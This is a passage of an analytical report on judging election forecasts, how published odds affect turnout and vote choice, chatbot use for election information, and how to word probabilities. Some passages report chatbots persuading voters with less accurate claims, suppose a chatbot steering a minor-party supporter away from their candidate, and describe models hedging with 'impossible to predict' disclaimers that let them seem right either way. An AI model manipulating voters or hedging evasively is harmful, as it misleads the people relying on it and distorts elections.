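The Senate result is only weak evidence that Silver Bulletin has a better model than The Economist, even though Silver Bulletin's score of 0.032 is about a seventh of The Economist's 0.230 (lower is better). Silver Bulletin gave the Democrats an 82% chance of winning, and The Economist gave them 52%. Their win therefore favors Silver Bulletin by 0.82/0.52, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who thought the two models equally likely to be right beforehand should now put about 61% on Silver Bulletin's and 39% on The Economist's.

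A Republican win would have favored The Economist over Silver Bulletin by 0.48/0.18, or about 2.7 to 1. The result barely distinguishes Silver Bulletin from FiftyPlusOne, since 82% and 79% differ by a ratio of only 1.04. One election is much more informative about extreme forecasts. If a chatbot had given Democrats a 1% chance, their win would have favored Silver Bulletin over the chatbot by 82 to 1.

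Each additional election makes it easier to judge forecasters' skill, but progress is slow. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who guesses at random. If the forecaster picks the right president 75% of the time, then after one election the forecaster is ahead with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%, behind with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and otherwise tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Telling a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 89% every time from a rival who says 85% takes 2,588 years.

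A midterm seems to get around this problem, since it has hundreds of races. But if polls miss in the same direction everywhere, the races don't provide hundreds of separate tests. In a simplified case, Grimmer and colleagues show that the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where N is the number of races in each election, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance for a single race and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's success in one race and in another. Adding races shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 35 Senate races of 2026 carry as much information as about 8 independent ones, and all 435 House races carry as much as about 10.

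The simplification treats every race as equally hard to call, which exaggerates how much we can learn from safe seats. The paper is about presidential elections, so its timescales don't carry over directly to Congress. The point about shared errors does carry over, because a national polling miss affects House and Senate races too.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races made the day before the vote. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was too close to call when the company published them. With a Republican win there, both scores would be worse, but superforecasters would still lead, 0.108 to 0.130.

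Over 16 races, a difference of 0.015 adds up to about 0.24 points. Five races account for all of it:

| Race, won by the Democrat | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' advantage in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

In all five races, superforecasters gave the Democrat the better chance and the Democrat won. That could reflect five separate good judgments or a single judgment that Democrats would do better than the polls suggested. Polling averages for the competitive Senate races leaned Republican by 3.8 points in Verasight's comparison, so anyone who was a little more optimistic about Democrats everywhere would have gained in every close race. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the superforecasters' lead would have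 shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

Choosing a chatbot's sources by who came first in 2026 would therefore be a mistake. Poll-based models, markets and superforecasters all gave useful odds, and the best of them differed too little to matter to someone asking a chatbot on the eve of the vote.

### Outcomes that models treat as nearly impossible

Testing forecasts on decades of races can expose errors that don't show up in a single election. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, examined the model that political scientists usually apply to congressional elections. For each of 10,778 contests between 1954 and 2020, they used the model to calculate a range of vote shares that should miss the result only once in 10,000 times. If the model were right, there would have been about one miss in the whole period, but there were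 61, including 12 in 1958.

The standard model wrongly assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones almost impossible, and that errors in different districts are independent. A 2006 race in Texas shows the problem with the bell curve. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader who regularly won his district by 35 points or more, resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot. Republicans had to run a write-in candidate, and the Democrat won by more than 8 points. Nobody could have predicted that particular chain of events, but something similar happens somewhere in most election years.

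Ebanks and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution with fatter tails, so large errors are rare but possible, and added a random national swing that moves every district together. Their model had one surprise in the 10,778 contests instead of 61.

The national swing matters most for totals, where shared errors don't cancel out. The researchers' new model gave ranges only about 1.4 times as wide as the standard model's for a single district, but about five times as wide for nationwide quantities such as the vote in the median House seat. The result for that seat fell outside the standard model's 95% range in 20 of 27 elections, when it should have done so in one or two. It never fell outside the new model's range, but even with a correct 95% range, there would be about a one in four chance of no misses in 27 elections.

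This criticism applies less to FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin, which already allow for shared errors, than to the academic model the researchers tested. Forecasters who give an outcome a 26% or 30% chance should expect to see it fairly often, so South Carolina in 2026 was not a surprise of this kind. The criticism applies more to a chatbot that does its own arithmetic on poll leads, or that turns "safe Republican" into 99.9%.

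The same researchers' 2026 forecast gave Democrats a 95% chance of winning the House. Ebanks recalls that the first draft of their website, which Claude coded, showed 33% because the program was using placeholder data while the real model output downloaded. The real data raised the figure to 87% within the hour. A reader who saw only the draft map could not have known that its figure came from placeholder data.

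The Brier score is bad at detecting overconfidence about rare events. Suppose a chatbot gives a 1-in-10,000 chance to outcomes that happen 61 times in 10,778, or about 0.6% of the time. This error worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.00003, which would disappear in rounding. To find the problem, a developer would have to count how often candidates the chatbot called near-certain winners lost.

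## What a forecast does to voters, and what changes when a chatbot gives it

Using a Brier score to judge a forecast assumes that the forecast doesn't change the result. That assumption is safe for rain, but people can read an election forecast before they vote, and it may affect whether they turn out and whom they choose. A forecast could then prove right or wrong because people saw it.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

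In 1954, the social scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a forecaster could publish an accurate election forecast by allowing for how voters would react to it. He considered two possible reactions. In a bandwagon effect, a candidate gains votes because people expect that candidate to win. In an underdog effect, the expected loser gains votes.

Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote if forecasts had no influence, and that there is a mild bandwagon effect. If p is the published vote share,

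actual share = 0.48 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

Suppose a candidate would get 48% of the vote without a forecast, and each point that a published forecast falls below 50% lowers that share by 0.2 points, because some voters abandon a candidate who looks likely to lose. If a forecaster publishes 48%, the candidate gets 47.6%. If the forecaster publishes 47.6% instead, the candidate gets 47.52%. Repeating this correction leads toward 47.5%, a forecast that comes true exactly, since 0.48 + 0.2 × (0.475 − 0.5) = 0.475. If there is an equally strong underdog effect instead, the 0.2 becomes −0.2 and the forecaster should publish about 48.3%.

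Simon proved that some published vote share will match the actual one whenever the actual share depends continuously on the published share, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. He used a result from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single vote share a graph is enough. On a graph of the actual share against the published share, the curve can't start below zero or end above 100%, so if it has no breaks it must meet the diagonal line on which the two shares are equal.

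If the vote doesn't change continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. For example, the favorite's supporters might relax while the other side rallies, so that a candidate forecast to get 50% or more ends up with 49%, and one forecast to get less ends up with 51%. Any published share would then be wrong.

Critics have questioned whether real voters can meet Simon's condition, because votes come in whole ballots. John Barrow (1998), in a letter printed in *In short*, objected that the theorem "cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Strictly speaking, the objection is fair, because the vote share in an electorate of 1,000 people moves in steps of 0.1 points and may never exactly match the forecast. The objection matters much less if a forecaster rounds to the nearest point in an electorate of millions, provided that few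 people change their minds at any one published number.

The jump at 50% is the more practical problem because the expected winner changes there. A chatbot that names a winner without giving odds has only two possible answers, and both would be false if voters reacted as in the example above.

Simon's result doesn't show how strongly voters react to a forecast, and adjusting for a bandwagon effect makes the forecast worse if the real effect favors the underdog. The result also doesn't guarantee that only one forecast would come true. Suppose voters react much more strongly, so that the actual share is 0.5 + 1.5 × (p − 0.5), but each side has enough loyal supporters to keep the result between 40% and 60%. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% would then all come true, and the forecaster would in effect be choosing the winner.

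Even an accurate forecast can reduce a candidate's share of the vote. In the first example, the candidate gets 47.5% instead of 48%, and so falls short of half the vote by 2.5 points instead of 2. When voters react this mildly, an accurate forecast can't change the winner, but an inaccurate one can. A candidate who would otherwise get 50.5% drops to 49.9% if voters see a forecast of 47%, because 0.505 + 0.2 × (0.47 − 0.5) = 0.499.

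Simon also assumed that everyone sees the same public forecast. Chatbots give their forecasts in private, and two users may get different numbers. To apply Simon's method, a developer would have to estimate how all these answers together affected the vote, without knowing what else each user had read.

### Win probabilities and the decision to vote

All of this depends on how strongly voters react. For turnout, researchers often start from a model that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968, in which a person votes if

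P × B + D > C

Here P is the person's estimate of their chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of having their preferred side win, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A lopsided forecast lowers P without changing the other terms. The actual chance is close to zero in almost any large election, so a forecast should hardly matter to someone who estimates it accurately and decides strictly by this formula. It can matter to people who overestimate the chance, or who feel that voting is pointless when the result looks certain.

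In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret a forecast and how they act on it. In the first experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who didn't. Some saw the like-minded candidate's expected vote share, from 45% to 55%, some saw the equivalent win probability, from 13% to 87%, and others saw both.

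People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Part of the gap came from confusion, since 8.6% of the people who saw only a win probability gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

People who saw the 87% win probability put the candidate's chance of winning at 69.9% on average, while people who saw the 55% vote share put it at 59.6%. If the true chance was 87%, the win probability gave people a better idea of the candidate's chance of winning but a worse idea of the margin. Clearer wording might help people judge the margin without making their estimates of the chance of winning less accurate.

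About 93% of participants in every group said they would vote in the invented race. People can say they will vote without giving anything up, so the researchers also built a game in which voting cost money. Each of 1,171 players started with $15 and played five rounds on randomly assigned teams. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a win probability that the researchers had set at random.

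Players voted less as the win probability moved away from 50%, and whether their team was ahead or behind made no clear difference. Moving 20 points from even odds lowered the voting rate by 3.4 percentage points, and moving 40 points lowered it by 6.9. In a follow-up, the researchers told players that their group had from about 32 to 512 members. Group size had no detectable effect, so the players evidently weren't calculating their chance of casting the deciding vote.

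The researchers detected no effect from the vote share, but this is weak evidence that it affects voters differently from the win probability. Voting fell by 0.17 points for each point of win probability away from 50%, and by a similar 0.13 points for each point of vote share, although the second estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The vote shares stayed within 10 points of even, which left little variation for estimating their effect.

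Two accurate descriptions of the same race can get quite different reactions because the numbers people see differ in size. An expected vote share of 55% is 5 points from even, while the equivalent win probability of 87% is 37 points from even. By the game's estimates, showing the vote share would lower voting by about 0.7 points, and showing the win probability would lower it by about 6.3.

It is less clear how far the game applies to elections. Players had no party or civic duty to weigh against the $1 cost of voting. Since a vote could change the payoff by $4, a player who cared only about money should have voted only when the chance of deciding the result was above 25%. Most people who didn't vote at lopsided odds were saving money, so not all of them were confused. Real voters have other reasons to turn out, so the effect on them could be smaller.

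Westwood and colleagues suggested that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, when the best-known models gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. Forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected her to win comfortably. In surveys going back to 1952, people who thought one candidate would "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, and Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points.

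This evidence is suggestive, but people could have expected an easy win because of ordinary polls or news coverage, and those who expected one may differ from other voters in ways the surveys missed. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't say definitively whether forecasts had been decisive.

Forecasts can also influence people with much more power than a single voter. Westwood and colleagues cite James Comey, then the FBI director, who linked his certainty that Clinton would win to his announcement that the bureau was reopening its inquiry into her emails. Nobody can say how much of that certainty came from win probabilities.

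### Turnout when the result looks certain

The largest effect on real turnout appeared among voters who could learn the result before they voted. Until 2005, people in some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had made the result public. A reform then moved their vote a day earlier. In 2015, Rebecca Morton and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment, comparing turnout in these territories before and after the reform with turnout elsewhere in France. Knowing the result reduced turnout by 12 percentage points, according to Westwood and colleagues' summary of the study. Morton and colleagues also found that people who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner.

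That is a good argument for keeping exit polls secret until voting ends, as some blackout laws do, but a weaker one against forecasts, which leave real doubt about the result. Studies have generally found smaller effects when American television networks announced a winner while western states were still voting, perhaps partly because many people there had already voted by then.

Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman, John Morgan and Collin Raymond tested much less conclusive information. Before the 2010 elections for governor, they asked people how close they thought the race in their state would be. They then showed some respondents a poll with a narrow gap and others a poll with a wide one, and asked again. The polls changed people's beliefs, but those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. The researchers reported in 2020 that a much larger experiment by mail in 2014 also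 found little effect.

Westwood and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether people read a postcard. They cite other work in which a message about a close race raised turnout among people who received it by telephone. The objection is reasonable for the 2014 experiment, but it doesn't explain the 2010 result, because the researchers could see that those participants had taken in the information.

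The findings conflict less than they seem to. The French voters learned that the contest was over, whereas Gerber's participants learned only that a poll was closer or less close than they might have thought. A small change in how close a competitive race looks may not be enough to affect habitual voters. If the game's estimate held up to the point of certainty, it would imply a drop of about 8.5 points, close to the French figure, though this may be a coincidence.

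Gerber and colleagues also found that people greatly overestimate the chance of a very close election. Someone who does this may still think their vote could matter after reading a lopsided poll. They could become better informed and yet less likely to vote, so a company can't assume that accurate forecasts and high turnout always go together.

Simple comparisons between elections don't settle the matter either, because close races usually have higher turnout but also more campaign spending and door-knocking.

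### Joining the winner or helping the loser

Forecasts could also change whom people vote for. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes a survey experiment in which people were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls. There was also some evidence that people were less likely to support a party that was falling in the polls, and no evidence of an underdog effect. In an American survey experiment by Besco (2016), partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind. People who often discussed their vote with others reacted most, which could mean that they didn't want to be seen backing a loser.

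Non-experimental surveys are harder to interpret because voters' expectations and preferences influence each other. Bartels's *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns* studied the 1980 Democratic and Republican nomination contests and found evidence of bandwagons, but also found that people strongly projected their preferences onto their expectations. If a candidate's supporters are more likely to think that candidate will win, a simple correlation between expectation and preference will exaggerate the bandwagon effect.

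France offers stronger evidence, because many of its elections have two rounds. Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud studied 22,557 parliamentary and local contests, comparing candidates who finished the first round just ahead of a rival with those who finished just behind. When two candidates are almost tied, it is mostly luck which one places higher, but the higher-placed candidates did better in the second round. According to UCLA Anderson Review, both strategic voting and a bandwagon effect contributed, and the effects were as strong in recent elections as they were 60 years ago.

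A strategic voter avoids wasting a vote by picking a candidate who can beat the one they like least. Someone who likes a candidate more because the candidate is ahead has a different motive but may cast the same vote. Strategic voting requires more than two candidates. In a race between one Democrat and one Republican, voters have no tactical reason to switch, so the French results may have little bearing on most US Senate races. They are more relevant to primaries and to countries with many parties.

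Bandwagon and underdog effects can also offset each other. If 5% of voters move toward the leader and 4% move toward the candidate behind, a poll shows a change of only one point, although nearly a tenth of the electorate has reacted. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) connects the bandwagon effect with quick, rule-of-thumb thinking and the underdog effect with concern about fairness. If this is right, the balance between the two could vary with the candidates and with how much thought people give the question, so studies of different elections could find different effects and all be correct.

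### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Chatbot forecasts can have these effects only if people see them. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that in mid-October, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms. That is a small share, but it amounts to more than 20 million people.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the 427 users in the survey, 76% had asked about candidates' positions, the most common purpose. Another common use was checking claims they had come across elsewhere (71%), and 40% had asked for suggestions about how to choose a candidate. The reported purposes don't include asking who would win, so the number of users who wanted a forecast is unknown.

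Other surveys give somewhat different figures because they asked different questions. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research poll in which 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. This poll asked about people's intentions six months before the election, while Pew asked what they were actually doing. Only 9% of voters who were undecided between the parties expected to use a chatbot, so the people whose choice a forecast might most easily change were among the least likely to ask.

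The British figures are higher. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. More recently, *Voters are using AI to fact check* cited a finding by Demos, a British think tank, that one in five UK adults had used AI for information about the elections Demos studied, which included Scotland's. Demos counted AI search services as well as chatbots, which probably explains some of the increase.

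People can also see a forecast through AI search, without going to a chatbot. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that six in ten US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Nobody seems to know how many searches about who is winning produce an AI summary, but a company that restricts only its chatbot may miss the larger audience.

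If 8% of eligible voters asked a chatbot for a forecast, all heard that one party had a 70% chance, and reacted as players did in the game, turnout would fall by roughly 0.08 × 3.4, or about 0.27 percentage points. If both parties' supporters reacted equally, the lead would hardly change. If only the favorite's supporters reacted, and they made up half the group, the favorite would lose the votes of about 0.14% of eligible voters.

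That could matter in a race as close as Michigan in 2016, but almost nowhere else. The estimate assumes far more requests for forecasts than the surveys suggest, and it doesn't account for the many people who would have seen the same odds in the news. The effect could be larger if more people start using chatbots for politics, or if chatbots' forecasts affect people more than published ones do.

### What experiments with chatbots have tested

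Chatbots can change political opinions when instructed to persuade. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in December 2025, people talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential vote. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

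Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a larger study the same month, which tested 19 models on more than 700 issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with additional training in persuasion and up to 27% more persuasive with instructions on how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the persuasiveness of an answer full of facts is not evidence that the facts are right.

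Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute asked 2,858 people in Britain whether they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each participant then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and answered the questions again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

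None of these experiments tested an election forecast. Lin's and Hackenburg's chatbots argued for a side, and Luettgau's participants looked up information about issues. The persuasion results show what a model could do if it used a forecast as part of an argument, but not how a forecast alone affects voters. In such an argument, the model might tell a small party's supporter that their candidate can't win and that they should vote for someone else.

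Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how a chatbot's election forecast affects voters. Researchers could easily design one that randomly assigns people to receive a refusal, a win probability, an expected vote share, or the same win probability from a named forecasting site. They could ask participants about their expectations straight away and later check official records to see who voted.

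Measuring a forecast's effect on turnout takes a very large experiment. If about half of the participants would vote anyway, researchers need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. A company with a popular chatbot could run a test that large on its own, and effects on beliefs are much easier to measure. But deliberately giving users different forecasts before a real election would raise ethical problems, especially if some forecasts were less accurate. Using invented races would avoid these problems but make the experiment less realistic.

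Conversation is the biggest difference such an experiment could examine. A person who reads 87% on a website has to interpret it alone, while a chatbot's user can ask, "So is there any point in my voting?" The chatbot could explain that a strong favorite may still lose and that other races on the ballot are closer, or it could agree that the vote won't matter. The same forecast might raise or lower turnout depending on the chatbot's answer.

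### One answer for millions of people

People who worry about AI's influence on voters' beliefs often point out that a search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot returns what the AI Security Institute calls "a single, fluent answer". On the eve of the 2026 midterms, forecasts of the Senate put the odds of a Democratic win anywhere from about 52% to 82%, so anyone who read several could see that experts disagreed. A chatbot that gave everyone only one of these figures would hide the disagreement, and if that forecast was wrong, all of its users would be wrong in the same direction.

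A forecasting error can spread quickly. On election night in 2018, while western states were still voting, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mishandled partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood and colleagues describe how the odds of a Republican win on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and US government bond yields jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. FiveThirtyEight soon corrected its method. A chatbot that searched the web during that time could have repeated the error, and users who closed the conversation would never have seen the correction.

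But forecasts were repeated on a mass scale before chatbots. Cable news channels mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day during the 2016 campaign, and Google News listed more than 9,800 articles about such forecasts between August and Election Day. Chatbots might spread influence among more forecasters if they drew on different ones. That seems unlikely while they rely on much the same few sources, but a chatbot that reported the range of forecasts would give its users more information than a headline with one number.

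A second worry is how much voters trust a forecast from a machine. In a June 2026 poll reported in 660 AM The Answer's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters trusted AI not very much or not at all to provide accurate and unbiased information. When Change Research asked voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves were more accurate about candidates, 14% chose AI and 36% chose the candidates. According to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics.

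Most people in these surveys don't ask chatbots about elections, so the results are only partly reassuring. The groups that use chatbots most for politics also trust them more. And if 71% of chatbot users with election questions use a chatbot to check claims from elsewhere, many of them may be especially likely to mistake a forecast the chatbot copied for a second opinion.

Psychologists have found that people can give an algorithm too much weight or too little. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues showed that people often relied more on the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than a person. A chatbot's forecasts might therefore have more influence before its first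 obvious mistake than afterward, though neither study tested chatbots or elections.

Company interests are harder to dismiss, because AI companies have a stake in who wins. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Anthropic has given money to a group that favors stronger rules. There is no evidence that either company has altered a forecast for political reasons. It also isn't clear from the evidence on turnout which way a company would want to alter one, since inflating a candidate's odds might win over some voters and make others complacent.

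Anyone can check a figure that a chatbot attributes to a published forecast, but a user can't see whether a probability the model worked out itself leans toward one party. This is a good reason for chatbots to name their sources, and for outsiders to compare the chatbots' answers with published odds across many races.

The usual reply to these worries is that forecasts are already public and voters are entitled to them. Knowing who is likely to win can help a voter choose sensibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. A voter can't judge such advice without some idea of each candidate's chances.

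The case also shows that advice can contain a forecast the voter doesn't notice. Bass and Raman finished in the top two, ahead of Pratt. If Bass was fairly safe and Raman was Pratt's main competition for second place, a vote for Raman would have done more to stop him than a vote for Bass. A chatbot that stated its expectations would have let the voter check its reasoning, while one with a rule against predictions might have given the same advice without stating them.

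Voters form expectations even without forecasts. Bartels's work suggests many will assume their own candidate is doing well, and Gerber's suggests they will expect a closer race than the polls support. That is a strong reason to let chatbots report published odds for a contest like control of the Senate, where a user could find them elsewhere in a minute.

The reply is much weaker for an election that nobody else has forecast. In a race for a county office or a school board, there may be no polls, markets or models, so the chatbot's forecast would be the only one available. Fewer people would notice if it was wrong. The electorate is also smaller, so discouraging a few dozen people could change the result.

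## Wording a probability so that readers understand it

A chatbot that gives a forecast should word it carefully, because readers easily misjudge probabilities, as the experiments by Westwood and colleagues showed. Besides the probability, readers need to know how far forecasters disagree, how many votes or seats they expect each side to get, how recent the figures are, where they come from and what could prove them wrong.

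*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) reviews how forecasters present their odds and why they might report odds that differ from what they believe. Morris of FiftyPlusOne co-wrote it.

### How precise the number should be

In September 2020, The Economist's model predicted that Joe Biden would win 54% of the two-party vote. To see how precise a win probability can be, Gelman and colleagues assumed that this forecast had a standard deviation of 2 points and that Biden needed 51.7% to win the Electoral College. His expected share was (54 − 51.7)/2 = 1.15 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives him an 87.5% chance of winning. With an expected share of 53.5%, his chance would have been 81.6%.

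An error of half a point in the expected vote, which no forecaster can rule out, therefore moves the win probability by about 6 points. A change of 1 point in the win probability corresponds to only about 0.1 points of the vote. Gelman and colleagues concluded that decimals in a win probability are meaningless and that even the last digit of a whole percentage gives readers no information. Raising the assumed standard deviation from 2 points to 3 also lowers Biden's chance to 77%.

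Rounding to the nearest 10% causes other problems. A 96% chance becomes 100%, which looks like certainty, and a forecast that slips from 85% to 84% seems to drop from 90% to 80%. The Economist and FiveThirtyEight compromised on whole percentages in 2020. For a chatbot, rounding to the nearest 5% seems reasonable, except near 0% and 100%, where differences such as that between 95% and 99% matter.

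News coverage can make a tiny change look important. Palmer (2026), in *Nate Silver Makes Huge Senate Call on Eve of Election*, reported that the Democrats' odds had reached 80%, under the label "Starts with an 8!" Silver himself had remarked on the new first digit, but he also wrote that the latest polls had moved his model less than he expected. Morris and Marriner gave FiftyPlusOne's final Senate figure as 79% in one paragraph and 80% in another, and the one-point difference did not matter to readers.

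### Percentages, "8 in 10" and words

Palmer gave Silver's forecast both as 80% and as an "8-in-10 chance". Psychologists have found that counts like this make some risks easier to grasp. For example, a doctor might say that out of 10,000 people tested, 600 will test positive and 150 of those will have the disease. Counts suit an election less well because it happens only once, and it is odd to imagine holding it 100 times. Still, Gelman and colleagues think counts may draw attention to the less likely outcome, whose probability readers tend to round down to zero.

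A comparison with past elections can help more than either format. Morris, quoted by Political Wire, gave Democrats a "99-in-100 chance" of winning the House and added that no past House polling miss had been large enough to save the Republican majority. The comparison tells readers that Republicans would keep the House only if the polls missed by more than they ever had in a House election.

Words alone are less reliable than numbers. Research cited by Gelman and colleagues found that different people attach quite different probabilities to phrases such as "probable" and "nearly certain". Experts' race ratings have a similar problem, because the same label can correspond to different probabilities. Morris and Marriner found that in the midterms from 2010 to 2022, the president's party won about 86% of the House seats that the Cook Political Report rated as leaning toward it, less than 2%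 of those rated as leaning toward the opposition, and about 40% of the "toss-ups".

The probability assigned to each label can change the overall forecast considerably. When Morris and Marriner treated every toss-up as 50–50 and every "lean" as 75–25, the 2026 ratings implied a 62% chance that Democrats would win the Senate. When they used the actual results of past races with each label, the chance rose to 76%. A chatbot should therefore put a number next to "likely" or "leaning". OpenAI's 2025 default favored everyday language over percentages, which left readers to supply their own numbers.

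Words work better than numbers for explaining why a forecast is uncertain. Some research suggests that readers take a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty because of X" more seriously than a numerical range. Gelman and colleagues caution that nobody can say how strongly to word such a sentence, because there is no correct reaction to compare readers' reactions with. They recommend giving the specific reason for the doubt, which is more useful than a general reminder that anything can happen.

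### Ranges, seats and dates

Readers who see only win probabilities can think that forecasters disagree much more than they do. In 2020, The Economist gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%, but their forecasts of his vote share were about 54% and 53%, with standard errors of about 2 and 3 points.

Gelman and colleagues consider vote shares the best way to understand a forecast's uncertainty. Shares and seat counts also make a forecast easier to judge afterward, because readers can see whether a forecast of 53 seats missed by one seat or by ten. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) criticizes Grimmer and colleagues for a calculation that scored each election only as a right or wrong call, although forecasters also predict the margin.

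All of this can fit into a few lines. FiftyPlusOne launched its forecast with a time (6 a.m. Eastern on August 3), an 85% chance of a Democratic House, an expected lead of 7 points in the national House vote, give or take 5, and a median of 230 seats, with a range of 211 to 253. The time matters because a forecast can change within a day, as Silver's Senate figure did when it moved from 80% to 81.5% on November 2.

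### Why forecasters shade their numbers

Most people who look up a forecast want to know who will win, so forecasters have a reason to sound sure. Gelman and colleagues compare them to a car mechanic, who keeps more customers by naming a fault confidently than by admitting doubt. The neuroscientist Sam Wang and the cartoonist Scott Adams both kept their audiences after being wrong about the 2016 election. Wang had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning, and Adams had given Donald Trump a 98% chance of a landslide.

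Forecasters can also be tempted to understate their confidence, because a bold forecast that proves wrong can hurt their reputation more than one that proves right helps it. FiveThirtyEight's record up to 2019 fits this pattern. Events it called 80% likely happened about 88% of the time, and those it called 20% likely happened about 14% of the time, though these figures come from only a few election years.

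On election night in 1952, CBS withheld a computer forecast that turned out to be accurate. A UNIVAC computer put the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of Dwight Eisenhower and predicted that he would win 438 electoral votes, although polls had favored his opponent. CBS asked the statistician Max Woodbury to check the program, and a new run put the odds at 8 to 7, which Walter Cronkite read on the air. Woodbury then found that he had left out a zero and that the first odds had been correct. CBS told viewers about the first forecast only after Eisenhower had won with 442 electoral votes.

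AI companies probably feel both pressures. Users like a clear answer, but a screenshot of a confident miss could embarrass the company for years.

### "Impossible to predict", followed by a favorite

Opper's *who will win the midterms 2026?* contains eight models' full answers to that question, apparently from around the end of May 2026. Most began by calling a prediction impossible, unreliable or premature, then said which side had the advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 said that it was "genuinely impossible" to predict the result with confidence and that anyone who gave a confident answer was guessing. It then predicted that Democrats would take the House and Republicans would keep the Senate.

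A disclaimer that nobody can predict an election treats an uncertain result as one we know nothing about. Nobody can be sure who will win, but a party with a 70% chance is the favorite, and saying so is a prediction. The disclaimer also lets the chatbot look right whoever wins.

Opus 4.7 was the only one of the eight to put a probability on its forecast, writing that "most probable" might mean 40% to 50%. This helped because many readers would have taken the phrase to mean more than 50%.

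The election was about five months away, but several models' answers put it much further off. Grok 4.3's placed it more than two years away, GLM 5.1's referred to forecasting "two years out", and Opus 4.7's gave "more than a year". Kimi K2.6's answer expressed uncertainty about which party held the presidency. If these answers had begun with the date of the models' information, users could have spotted the problem at once.

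Vague wording also hid a disagreement among the models. Opper reported that all eight agreed on a Democratic advantage, although Opus 4.7 expected Republicans to hold the Senate and perhaps gain seats.

A stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The evidence is mixed. Alur and colleagues found their models underconfident, while Cassi found newer ones broadly well calibrated. Both findings come from systems built for forecasting. They don't show whether an ordinary chatbot's "I'm fairly confident" is reliable, because no one can score a phrase without first matching it to a number.

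### Checks an answer should pass

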